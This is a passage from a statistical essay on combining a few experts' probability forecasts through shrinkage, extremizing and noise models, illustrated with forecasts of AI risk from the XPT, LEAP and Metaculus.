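| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 10% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 10% |
| Inverse-gamma, parameters 0.001 | 9% |
| Inverse-gamma, parameters 0.000001 | 8% |

*σ² is fixed at 4. Estimates are averages in log-odds, converted back to probabilities.*

Six questions are more than Gelman's rough minimum for the uniform prior, but the choice of prior still changes the estimate from 10% to 14%. There is no agreed number of questions above which the prior stops mattering. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) notes that an informative prior does no harm when there are many groups, so an analyst can use one every time.

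The analyst can choose the scale by asking how much two related questions could plausibly differ. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes this approach for pairs of similar scientific studies. Suppose an analyst thinks that for 95% of pairs of AI questions in a set, the true odds differ by less than a factor of 50. The difference between two questions has standard deviation √2 × τ, so 1.96 × √2 × τ = ln(50), which gives τ = 1.4. A half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 leaves a 5% chance that τ exceeds 12.7, a value at which the odds of related events would typically differ from the target by a factor of 300,000. With three or four questions, a half-normal prior is probably more sensible because it gives much less probability to such large values.

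The same work also builds a prior from a large pool of similar pairs of studies, because one pair provides too little information. Past panels could supply a similar prior for AI risk. The XPT's 59 questions, for example, could show how much group answers typically vary within a topic, although answers may vary less on topics other than AI.

### Panels that split into camps

The normal distribution works badly when a panel contains two camps. For the 20% and 0.12% camps in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a single normal distribution centred between them in log-odds peaks at 1.7%, an answer neither camp would give.

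One alternative is a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, which makes occasional large departures less surprising. Suppose five experts average 78% on a question whose target is 6.1%, a distance of 4 in log-odds. With a normal distribution and B = 0.44, the estimate moves 44% of the distance to the target, to 38%. If true answers follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, the estimate moves only 19% of the distance, to 62%. A group average 1.0 from the target would move 41% of the way, almost as far as under the normal distribution. Heavy tails therefore help when a question's true answer really is far from the target. Heavy tails for the forecaster effects also keep one person's answer of 1 in 100 billion from dragging down the group average.

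A heavy-tailed distribution suits a panel with a few outliers, but two camps of similar size need separate distributions. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, built a three-level model in which experts belong to groups of like-minded people and the groups vary around an overall centre. An algorithm finds the groups by comparing how the experts answered test questions whose true answers are known. The model uses the same questions to widen the intervals of overconfident experts. In one study of child health insurance in Arkansas, 58% of the true values fell outside the experts' 90% intervals, when only 10% should have.

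The Arkansas study had four experts. The algorithm grouped the second and third together and put the first and fourth in separate groups of their own. On a question about how often teenagers would have check-ups, the first expert was confident the figure would be above 30, while the others expected about 20. The model's median was 23.8, compared with 20.8 for an equal mixture of the experts' distributions, partly because the first expert, as a group of one, had more than a quarter of the weight.

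The second study had 14 experts on a deer disease, with one group of six, one group of five and three experts who each formed their own group. If the groups differ much more than the people within them, each group counts about equally. A lone expert then has about a fifth of the total weight and a member of the largest group about one thirtieth, while a simple average would give each expert one fourteenth. This is a good way to avoid counting one school of thought six times, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone whose answers are merely odd. When there are three groups, the prior also largely determines the variance between groups.

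The camps on AI risk may be hard to find by this method. Hartley and French assume that people who answer the test questions alike will also agree on the main questions. In the XPT, however, the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so clustering on those indicators could put both camps in the same group. Analysts would have to group people by their long-run forecasts or stated reasons instead, and grouping by the forecasts risks creating camps out of random variation.

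When the camps are clear, as in the adversarial collaboration, the most informative report gives both centres. An analyst who needs one probability has to decide how likely each camp is to be right, which the 22 forecasts can't determine. Equal chances give a combined probability of 10%, and a one-in-five chance for the worried camp gives 4%.

### Converting the result to a probability

The model outputs a distribution of log-odds, which the analyst can turn into one probability in two ways. Converting the centre of the distribution gives the median probability, and converting every plausible value and then averaging gives the mean. The mean is higher for rare events because equal steps up and down in log-odds are unequal in probability. Starting from 1%, adding 2 to the log-odds gives 6.9%, while subtracting 2 gives 0.14%.

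In the AGI example, the shrunk estimate of 5.6% has a variance of τ²B = 0.44 in log-odds, and the mean probability is 6.6%. The gap between the estimate and the mean grows quickly with uncertainty. If the centre is 1% and the standard deviation is 2 in log-odds, the mean is 4.4%.

The converted centre summarizes a group's typical opinion better than the mean does. It changes less when the analyst alters the assumptions about the tails, and it can be compared across panels of different sizes. The mean depends on panel size because a smaller panel leaves more uncertainty. With a centre of 3%, σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, the mean is 3.6% for five experts and 3.2% for thirty, so the reported risk would fall as more people joined, even if the typical answer stayed the same.

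The mean is the right number for a decision if the distribution describes uncertainty about the event's probability. The chance of the event is then the arithmetic mean, as with the two equally credible experts at 10% and 1%, and an insurer who based premiums on the converted centre would lose money. A distribution that describes only uncertainty about what experts think is not enough, because it leaves out the chance that most of them are wrong. It is best to publish the converted centre with its interval, and to add the mean whenever the result will be used to calculate an expected loss.

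### Checking the model

A simple check is to remove one expert at a time and refit the model. Take the five invented answers of 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. Their geometric mean of odds is 0.47%, which rises to 2.1% without the lowest answer and falls to 0.15% without the highest. If the analyst shrinks toward 1% with σ² = 16 and τ² = 1, the estimate is 0.84%, which rises to 1.2% without the lowest answer and falls to 0.69% without the highest. The shrunk estimate is steadier mainly because the target has about three-quarters of the weight, so its stability is not evidence that 1% was a good choice.

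The analyst should therefore also vary the target and the prior. The four targets for AGI by 2030 gave estimates from 3.5% to 7.9%, and reporting only 5.6% would hide this range. For the prior, *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) suggests switching to another family with a similar centre and checking whether the conclusions change.

The most demanding check is to hide some forecasts, predict them from the rest, and count how many fall inside the predicted intervals. About 95% should fall inside their 95% intervals.

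In the XPT, for example, five domain experts gave a median probability of 25% that world economic growth will exceed 15% in some year before 2100. In a survey after the tournament, 23 domain experts, probably including those five, gave a median of 5% on the same question. With B = 0.44, pulling the 25% toward the superforecasters' 2.75% gives 10%, and pulling it toward the 16.9% of ten experts of all kinds gives 21%. Both results are closer than the original 25% to the later survey's 5%, and the superforecasters were the better target.

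The survey did not reward accuracy, and it ran around and after the release of ChatGPT, so some people may have changed their minds. But the superforecasters' median only rose from 2.75% to 3%, which suggests that most of the fall from 25% to 5% came from differences in who answered. A single question can't show which target works best in general. An analyst with a large panel could repeat the exercise on every question with at least thirty respondents. For each question, they would draw five respondents at random, shrink their average toward each candidate target, and compare the result with the average of the remaining respondents.

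## When should a small group's average be made more extreme?

*Extremizing* pushes a pooled forecast further from a baseline, such as 50% or a historical frequency, whereas shrinkage moves a small group's average toward a steadier value. The argument for extremizing is that people who know different things may each be only mildly confident when their combined evidence would justify much more confidence.

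### Two experts and a coin

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which two experts forecast whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. They know only that its chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so both start at 50%. Each then sees one flip land heads and raises their forecast to 2/3. The median, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds of these two forecasts are all 2/3.

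The average, 2/3, is correct if both experts saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the right forecast is 3/4. An analyst who hears only the two forecasts can't tell which case applies.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters estimate the chance that a coin drawn at random is the two-headed one. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so seeing one flip land heads takes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. If each forecaster sees a different flip land heads, their average is 2/3, but the two flips together take the odds to 4:1, a probability of 4/5.

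### The formula, and how it relates to shrinkage

The usual formula works in log-odds:

pooled = baseline + d × (average − baseline)

The number d is the *extremizing factor*. With d = 1, the pooled forecast is the plain average, and with d = 2 it is twice as far from the baseline as the average is. In the basket example, the baseline log-odds are 0 and the average is ln 2, or 0.69. The right answer of 4/5 has log-odds of 1.39, so d is exactly 2. For Neyman's coin, d is 1.58.

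The shrinkage formula, (1−B)y + Bμ, can take the same form:

shrunk = target + (1−B) × (average − target)

Shrinkage multiplies the distance between the average and a fixed anchor by a number between 0 and 1, and extremizing multiplies it by a number above 1.

Shrinking and extremizing lead to very different forecasts when applied to the 9% median probability of artificial general intelligence by 2030 from five AI experts in the XPT. Shrinking 9% toward the superforecasters' 1% with B = 0.44 gave 3.5%. Extremizing 9% away from that 1% with d = 1.53, a factor one theory recommends for five experts, gives 25%.

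Shrinkage treats part of the gap between 9% and 1% as luck in who answered, while extremizing treats the gap as the effect of evidence. Extremizing also assumes that each expert holds only part of that evidence.

An extremized estimate is a forecast of the event, whereas a shrunk estimate describes the group's opinion. It would be wrong to report the 25% as the opinion of AI experts, since it could be higher than any of the five experts' own forecasts.

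An analyst who believes both explanations can use both methods. If both methods use the same anchor, their multipliers combine into one, here 0.56 × 1.53 = 0.86. The estimate is then 6.7%, not far below the original 9%.

### Why an average can be too cautious

Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing in 2014, in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*.

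The first reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end tend to pull the arithmetic mean toward the middle. Suppose the best forecast is 95%, and two people miss it by 1.5 in log-odds in opposite directions. Their forecasts are 98.8% and 80.9%, with a mean of 89.9%. Averaging their log-odds gives 95%, so this reason doesn't apply to the geometric mean of odds.

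The second reason applies to every kind of average. A sensible forecaster knows that other people have useful information, and stays closer to the middle to allow for it. When everyone does this, averaging preserves their caution even though the group as a whole knows more than any member. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes Baron and colleagues' example of forecasters who all say 60% based on different information, where someone who knew all of it would "have a right to much higher confidence".

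Both reasons depend on the forecasters responding sensibly to their own evidence. If they overreact to it, the average may already be too extreme, and an analyst should sometimes move it toward the middle instead.

### How much the overlap matters

If the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule adds it up in log-odds, so the right factor is n, the number of experts. If all the experts saw the same evidence, the right factor is 1. Real panels fall somewhere in between.

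Neyman works out an intermediate case. He assumes that the experts' evidence follows a multivariate normal distribution, with one mean if the event will happen and the opposite mean if it won't. The best pooled forecast is then a weighted sum of the experts' log-odds. If all the experts are equally well informed and the evidence of any two has correlation ρ, the weights add up to

d = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

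This is also the formula for the effective number of experts, so with a correlation of 0.3 the analyst should multiply five experts' average distance from the baseline by 2.3. This correlation is between two experts' evidence among events that turn out the same way. Spiro and others measured a different correlation, the one between experts' errors, although shared sources should raise both.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar reach a similar formula on a slightly different scale. In their model, ρ is the share of one expert's information that another expert also has. An additional term raises the extremizing factor when the group together holds much of the relevant information. They conclude that analysts should extremize more when forecasters are numerous, expert and diverse, and less when they collaborate, share sources or face a difficult problem.

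Most of the AI risk panels are poor candidates for extremizing by this standard. The XPT's participants had shared much of their evidence in teams by the end. SaferAI's simulated experts all come from one language model, so their extremizing factor should be close to 1. LEAP's experts answer separately, but many of them have probably read the same papers.

### Factors fitted to past forecasts

An analyst with a record of resolved questions can use it to estimate d. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) develops a one-parameter pooling rule that in effect averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor, with 50% as the baseline. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, it beat several widely used pooling rules.

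According to Neyman, a factor of 2 worked well on those data, but the interval around the best factor ran from about 1.16 to 3.92. Those two factors would turn an average of 70% into 73% and 97%, respectively. The interval is so wide partly because there were only 69 outcomes to test whether the pooled forecasts were too cautious, however many people answered.

A fitted extremizing factor also depends on who was forecasting and when. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only about 4% underconfident in the following period. Extremizing improves underconfident forecasts whatever the cause, so a factor fitted to the early years would probably have made later forecasts too extreme.

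There are no AI catastrophe outcomes to fit an extremizing factor to, so an analyst has to borrow one from other kinds of questions or derive it from theory.

### A factor for the worst case

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derive an extremizing factor that doesn't require past data. They assume the analyst knows the baseline and the experts' forecasts but not how the experts' evidence overlaps. They then look for the pooling rule with the best worst-case performance across the possible overlaps.

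They measure performance by squared error. The *approximation ratio* is the pooling rule's improvement over the baseline, divided by the improvement that someone who saw all the experts' evidence would achieve.

Without restrictions on the evidence, no rule can guarantee any improvement. Suppose two experts each see a different random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each expert says 50%, although their two bits together determine the outcome. An analyst could not learn this from their forecasts. Something similar could happen with AI risk if one expert knew that a laboratory's monitoring had a blind spot, another knew that its newest model could exploit that blind spot, and neither fact was alarming on its own.

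Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that the more evidence one already has, the less another expert's evidence improves the forecast. Their exact condition, *projective substitutes*, is somewhat stronger. It requires that if two groups both learn one more expert's evidence, the first group gets no worse at predicting what the second believes. Diminishing returns are plausible for experts whose knowledge overlaps, but less so for specialists who each understand one part of a problem.

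Under this assumption, they recommend the factor

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The extremizing factor is 2(√7 − 2)/1 = 1.29 for two experts and 5(√61 − 2)/19 = 1.53 for five. It equals 1 for a single expert, which leaves that person's forecast unchanged, and approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the panel grows.

| Experts | Factor | One expert chosen at random | Plain average | Extremized average |
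|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.42 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 1.58 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

*Guaranteed share of the improvement that someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve.*

For five experts, no rule that ignores the baseline can guarantee more than 36%, so the 41% depends on knowing the baseline, not just on a better formula.

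The factor is a compromise between two possibilities. In the first, five experts all saw the same evidence. In the second, each saw a separate piece, and the pieces add up to the quantity they are forecasting. The table shows how far the pooled forecast is from the ideal one in each case, as a multiple of the baseline's squared error.

| Factor | Same evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0 | 0.64 |
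| 1.53 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 16 | 0 |

*Expected squared distance from the ideal forecast for five experts. The baseline scores 1.*

For five experts, a factor of 5 is ideal if their evidence doesn't overlap, but it can produce very bad forecasts if it does. Extremizing too little does much less harm, so the recommended factor, 1.53, is closer to 1 than to 5. In Neyman's model with normally distributed evidence, 1.53 is the right factor when the five experts' evidence has a correlation of about 0.57, and the factors for larger panels imply almost the same correlation. An analyst who thinks a panel's evidence overlaps more than that should use a smaller factor.

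### The test on Metaculus

In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), Jaime Sevilla applied the recommended factor to 899 resolved yes-or-no questions. He averaged the forecasts in log-odds and extremized the result from a baseline of 50% and, separately, from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved positively. He did this with all forecasts weighted equally and again with recent forecasts weighted more, as Metaculus does.

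| Pooling rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, more weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Extremized from 50%, best-fitting factor | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Extremized from 50%, recommended factor | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Extremized from 36%, recommended factor | 0.120 | 0.106 |

*Lower is better. Always forecasting 36% scores 0.230.*

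The recommended factor did as well as the best-fitting factors, 1.50 and 1.55, which Sevilla chose in hindsight. This is good evidence that extremizing was not just overfitting. Metaculus's own prediction scored 0.111, but on only 774 of the questions.

The gains from extremizing are modest. Extremizing from a baseline of 50% lowered the Brier score by 0.004 or 0.005, while giving recent forecasts more weight lowered it by 0.014. Moving the baseline from 50% to 36% then helped about as much as extremizing from 50% had.

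The 36% comes from the same questions Sevilla used for the test, so a forecaster at the time could not have known it exactly. He checked whether the rate had been stable over time and found weak evidence that it had. He tentatively recommends the 50% version and is more hesitant about the historical baseline.

The test also can't show how the method works for a panel of five. Most Metaculus questions attract dozens of forecasters, so the recommended factor was usually close to its maximum of 1.73.

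### Doubts about the recipe

After seeing a draft from Sevilla, Neyman thought the factor should ultimately come from data, with the theory only as a guide. He also questioned whether the approximation ratio is the right thing to maximize, and suggested KL divergence, which penalizes large errors in odds. This matters for rare events because the squared error between 0.3% and 3% is only about 0.0007, although one is ten times the other.

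The theorem is also about estimates of quantities that can take any value, such as economic growth, not probabilities. Applied directly to probabilities, the formula can give impossible results. With a baseline of 50%, an average of 3% and a factor of 1.69, the extremized forecast is about −30%. Sevilla avoids this by working in log-odds, but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds there. In his thesis, Neyman lists how to pool probabilities robustly as an open question.

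One of the paper's authors commented on Sevilla's post that a better rule would probably extremize less when forecasters agree closely, because close agreement suggests they know the same things.

Some forecasts may also be too extreme before the analyst adjusts them. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) considers an event with a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. The platform averages each forecaster's Brier score over the time the question is open. Someone who honestly says 60% and later 0% can expect a score of 0.168, while someone who starts at 75% instead can expect a better score of 0.150.

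The exaggeration improves the forecaster's expected score because the question closes early if the event happens, so the 75% forecast counts in full. If the event doesn't happen, the perfect 0% forecast in the second half dilutes the error. Extremizing forecasts made under such a rule would exaggerate them a second time.

### Rare events and the choice of baseline

Extremizing is often described, without mention of a baseline, as moving the average toward 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. This amounts to using a baseline of 50%, which can move a forecast of an uncommon event in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a place where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so combining their evidence should push the forecast above 30%, not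 down toward 0%.

In the XPT, 29 AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The recommended extremizing factor for 29 people is 1.69. If we treat the median as an average in log-odds (−3.48), extremizing from a baseline of 50% lowers the forecast to 0.28% (−3.48 × 1.69 = −5.88). Extremizing from a baseline of 1%, which has log-odds of −4.60, raises it to 6.3% (−4.60 + 1.69 × 1.12 = −2.70).

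| Baseline | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 6.3% |
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' median) | 12% |
| 0.1% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 62% |

*The AI experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, with a factor of 1.69.*

Each time the baseline falls by a factor of ten, the odds of the extremized forecast rise by a factor of about five. Someone who starts out thinking that human extinction is almost inconceivable would therefore get the highest forecast from the same 29 answers. This follows from the assumptions, because an expert would need very strong evidence to move from 0.01% to 3%, and 29 experts with even partly different evidence of that strength would together have an overwhelming case.

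A baseline of 50% is hard to defend here. It implies that the experts thought extinction by 2100 was as likely as not before they considered any evidence about AI, and that the evidence then lowered their estimates. A 50% baseline is reasonable for a question about which of two candidates will win an election, but for extinction it is mainly a convention.

The historical frequency is zero, which has no finite log-odds, so it can't be used directly. Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Humanity has survived for roughly 300,000 years, or about 3,850 periods of 78 years, so the rule gives about a 0.026% chance of extinction in the next one. Extremizing away from that baseline turns the experts' 3% into 46%.

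The 46% is not credible because almost all of the move from 0.026% to 3% comes from facts that every forecaster knows. Companies are building increasingly capable AI, and nothing like it existed for the first 300,000 years. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* treats the baseline as a probability known to both the experts and the decision maker. The baseline should therefore include public knowledge about AI, and only the evidence that differs between experts should count toward extremizing.

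Nobody has recorded such a baseline for AI extinction, but commenters on Sevilla's post proposed two ways to find one. The first is to use an earlier pooled forecast of the same question. LEAP asks about AI catastrophes, so its organisers could repeat the question and use the old median as the baseline for the new one. But this would amplify every change between the two surveys, including changes that occur only because different people answered.

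The second is to recruit people with training in calibration but little knowledge of the subject, ask them not to do much research, and use their pooled forecast as the baseline for the experts. Sevilla liked this idea. The XPT's superforecasters look like such a group, and using their median of 0.38% as the baseline would turn the experts' 3% into 12%. However, that median already reflects months of discussion with the experts. The superforecasters largely rejected the experts' arguments, which is a reason for less confidence in the 3%.

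A baseline that included everything the forecasters have in common would probably be much closer to their forecasts. With a baseline of 2%, the recommended factor turns 3% into 4.0%. The remaining differences between experts may also come less from private evidence than from different judgements of the same public arguments. If so, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's analysis supports a plain average, which works well when people assess the same information and make small, separate mistakes.

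## How much of the disagreement among a few forecasters is noise?

Two people can disagree about AI risk because they know different things, or because one or both have made mistakes. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives an example of the first cause. An analyst in Russia and another in the United States, each following the local news, will forecast world politics differently even if neither makes an error.

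If forecasters disagree because they have different evidence, the analyst should extremize the average. If they disagree because of *noise*, meaning random error unrelated to the event, the average is probably further from the baseline than the evidence justifies, and the analyst should shrink it. Most panels disagree for both reasons, so the analyst has to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise.

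### Disagreement without mistakes

In the partial information model of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, forecasters disagree only because they have different evidence. The model represents everything relevant to an event as a pool of tiny pieces of information, some pointing toward the event and some against it. The event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pool and makes the best possible forecast from it. In the simplest version, δ is the same for everyone, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common.

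The model uses *probits* instead of log-odds. The probit of a probability is the point on a standard normal curve with that probability below it, so 50% has a probit of 0, 16% about −1 and 2.3% about −2. Averaging probits gives nearly the same result as averaging log-odds.

With a baseline of 50%, the best pooled forecast is the average probit multiplied by

c × √[(1−δ)/(1−cδ)], where c = n/[1 + (n−1)λ]

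An analyst can estimate δ and λ from a single set of forecasts. Forecasts far from 50% suggest well-informed forecasters, and forecasts close together suggest a lot of shared evidence. Suppose five people answer 50%, 50%, 31%, 25% and 12.5%. Their average probit is −0.46, which corresponds to a probability of 32%. The best-fitting values are δ = 0.29 and λ = 0.41, which give a multiplier of 2.35 and a pooled forecast of 14%.

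Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested the method on 44 superforecasters' answers to 123 questions about world events, treating each question separately. The method's Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for averaging in log-odds or probits and 0.132 for the arithmetic mean. Every question had at least 17 forecasts, so the test shows little about panels of five.

The model's weakness is that it extremizes whenever any two forecasts differ, and does so more when they differ more. If a careless sixth person joined the panel and widened the spread without changing the average, the pooled forecast would move further from 50%.

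### Bias, information and noise

The Bias-Information-Noise (BIN) model allows forecasters to make mistakes. They still see part of the relevant evidence, but they also react to things that have nothing to do with the event. Let T be the total of all relevant evidence, scaled to have a variance of 1, and let Z be the total that one forecaster perceives. The model defines:

- Bias: the average of Z minus the average of T.
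- Information: the covariance of Z and T.
- Noise: the variance of Z minus its covariance with T.

Forecasters don't know their own bias and noise, so they answer as if they had neither. Suppose a forecaster has no bias and equal amounts of information and noise, 0.3 each, on questions with a baseline of 50%. When this forecaster answers 90%, the event happens only about 72% of the time. The correction multiplies Z by information/(information + noise), which has the same form as the weight 1−B that shrinkage gives to a group's own average.

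In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used the model to find out why pooling improves forecasts. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of forecasters for a four-year tournament run by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies.

They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before a question resolved, noise reduction improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. With the arithmetic mean, added bias and lost information cancelled about 0.02 of that gain. Averaging in probits avoided nearly all of that loss.

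Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, were best at combining the different things people knew. For superforecasters, no statistical method that worked without past results was significantly better than averaging their forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues conclude that most of the superforecasters' remaining disagreement was probably noise.

Forecasters differed most in what they knew just before a question resolved, when news was coming out. Further from resolution, they knew about equally little, and most of the improvement came from reducing noise and bias. For long-range forecasts, the researchers therefore suggest giving everyone relevant base rates and then averaging their probits. They only studied horizons up to about 60 days, but the argument seems even stronger for a catastrophe by 2100, which few people have private evidence about.

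### A method for one-off questions

Estimating bias, information and noise takes many resolved questions. Satopää's *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* (2022) offers a method for a single unresolved question. There is a limit to how much forecasters who make no mistakes can disagree, and the method treats any disagreement beyond that limit as noise.

In the partial information model, differences in evidence can produce only limited disagreement. Five people who each see only a small part of the evidence have no reason to move far from the baseline. If each sees most of it, their evidence must overlap a lot, so their forecasts will be similar.

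The limit follows from the fact that n people together can't know more than the whole pool. For equally informed forecasters, this requires

λ ≥ (n − 1/δ)/(n−1)

The variance of the forecasters' probits around their common level is δ(1−λ)/(1−δ). Putting in the smallest allowed λ gives

largest variance = 1/(n−1)

whatever the value of δ. The table shows what this means for a panel centred on 5%.

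| Forecasters | Largest standard deviation, in probits | One standard deviation either side of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.4% to 26% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.6% to 13% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 2.4% to 9.5% |
| 30 | 0.19 | 3.4% to 7.2% |

*How much equally informed forecasters can disagree without noise.*

The five invented forecasts used earlier, from 0.001% to 30%, have a variance of 2.0 in probits, which is eight times the limit of 0.25 for five people. Differences in evidence alone would produce a spread this wide in fewer than one in 500,000 panels, so at least seven-eighths of the disagreement is probably noise. The XPT's 156 non-zero forecasts of extinction caused by AI have a variance of about 1.8, far above the limit of 0.006 for 156 people.

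However, the model assumes that all forecasters start from the same baseline, so its noise includes both carelessness and disagreement between careful people who start from different baselines or weigh the same argument differently. Such differences probably explain most of the XPT's spread. The limit is also looser if a few people know much more than the others.

Satopää's method considers every possible split of the disagreement between evidence and noise, weights each split by how well it explains the forecasts, and averages the results. The user supplies the forecasts and the forecasters' common baseline. The software manual, *Calculate the Revealed Aggregator of Probability Predictions*, calls the part due to evidence "rational disagreement" and the rest "irrational disagreement".

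On data from the US intelligence tournament, the method's Brier score was about 20% better than that of simple averaging and 10–25% better than those of other common pooling rules. Almost all of the improvement came from better calibration.

### Does it work with five forecasters?

The 20% probably doesn't apply to a panel of five. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues drew 250 random groups of each size, from 5 to 75 people, and compared the method with simple averages on each. Larger groups of untrained people benefited more, because the method assumes that they hold more evidence in total and extremizes more. With five people, it improved on individual forecasts, partly by reducing bias and using more of the group's information, but only as much as a probit average did, which an analyst can calculate on a pocket calculator.

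With fewer than about 20 noisy forecasters, the method can also shrink the average toward the baseline, which is sensible for a small group. The same formula can therefore extremize or shrink, depending on the data. But it did worse than a probit average in groups made up almost entirely of teammates, who had talked to each other. This was because their disagreement was nearly all noise, and the method still treated some of it as evidence. The XPT's participants also worked in teams.

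The tests included no groups smaller than five, although the software, documented in *sample aggregator*, accepts as few as two forecasts. Before fitting their model, the researchers also changed every forecast of 0% to 1% and every forecast of 100% to 99%. This matters little for questions about next month's news, but AI catastrophe forecasts are often well below 1%.

The main obstacle is that five answers contain too little information. The manual's example uses almost the same five forecasts as above (50%, 50%, 31.25%, 25% and 12.5%) with a baseline of 50%. The table shows three ways a model with evidence and noise but no bias can explain their disagreement.

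| Disagreement due to noise | Share of the evidence each forecaster has | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 14% |
| Half | 22% | 26% |
| All | 14% | 36% |

*The probit average of the five forecasts is 32%.*

All three explanations fit the forecasts equally well. In this model, the answers to one question have only two useful features, their average distance from the baseline and their spread, but there are three unknowns: how much evidence each person has, how much of it they share, and how much noise they add. The five answers alone therefore aren't enough to choose between extremizing to 14% and shrinking to 36%, so the choice depends on the prior built into the method.

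Even the two features are uncertain. With five forecasts, the true variance could plausibly be from about a third of the measured variance to eight times the measured variance. The average distance from the baseline is effectively a single observation, and it depends on which baseline the analyst chooses. On the tournament data, Satopää got similar results whether the baseline was 50% or the average of each question's third-day forecasts. The choice would matter much more for AI extinction, where plausible baselines differ by factors of a hundred. The software can average over a range of baselines, but the baseline then becomes a fourth unknown.

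### When to move toward the baseline

Noise isn't the only reason to make an average less extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues, in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show that *anti-extremizing*, moving the pooled forecast from the average toward the baseline, can be right even when nobody makes a mistake. They distinguish three types of information:

- Prior information, which the experts and the decision maker all know. This is the baseline.
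- Private information, which only one expert knows.
- Shared information, which all the experts know but the decision maker doesn't.

Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a new loan will default. Everyone starts by thinking the default rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so the baseline is 50%. Each expert then checks two past loans. The first finds two defaults and answers 75%. The second finds one default and one repaid loan and answers 50%. The average is 62.5%.

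If the experts checked four different loans, they saw three defaults. Bayes' rule gives (3+1)/(4+2) = 67%, so the analyst should extremize. But if one loan was in both samples, it must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. That makes two defaults in three loans, and the right answer is (2+1)/(3+2) = 60%. This is closer to the baseline than the average is, because the average counts the shared default twice.

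The same pair of forecasts can therefore call for extremizing or anti-extremizing. Private information favours extremizing because each expert's forecast already includes the baseline, so averaging the forecasts gives the baseline too much weight. If some of that information is shared instead, the experts have less evidence in total, so the right pooled forecast is less confident. In the version of the model with normally distributed evidence, anti-extremizing is right for some combinations of forecasts even without shared information, and for more combinations when some information is shared.

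Lichtendahl and colleagues estimated the best weights from data on about a million home loans and 73,000 used cars, and their method was more accurate than existing ones. The forecasts came from statistical models rather than people, and both datasets included outcomes to learn from. A panel forecasting an AI catastrophe has no such outcomes, so the analyst has to judge how much information the experts share.

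### What no pooling rule can guarantee

Another approach is to look for a rule that does reasonably well however the experts' evidence overlaps. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky began this line of work in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) by measuring a rule's *regret*, which is how much larger its expected squared error is than that of someone who knows all the experts' evidence and how it fits together.

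Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study an analyst who combines two experts' forecasts without knowing the baseline. If the analyst assumes nothing about how much the experts' evidence overlaps, the lowest worst-case regret any rule can achieve is exactly 0.25, which the analyst can get by always answering 50%. If the evidence is independent once the true state of the world is known, a rule that combines the experts' log-odds cuts the worst-case regret to about 0.026, so nearly all of the gain comes from the assumption about overlap.

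An example adapted from Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar shows why we can learn so little from the forecasts. The world is in one of four equally likely conditions, A, B, C or D, and the chance of the event depends on the condition. One expert learns only whether the condition is in the set {A, B}, and the other only whether it is in {A, C}.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event, first version | 40% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
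| Chance of the event, second version | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

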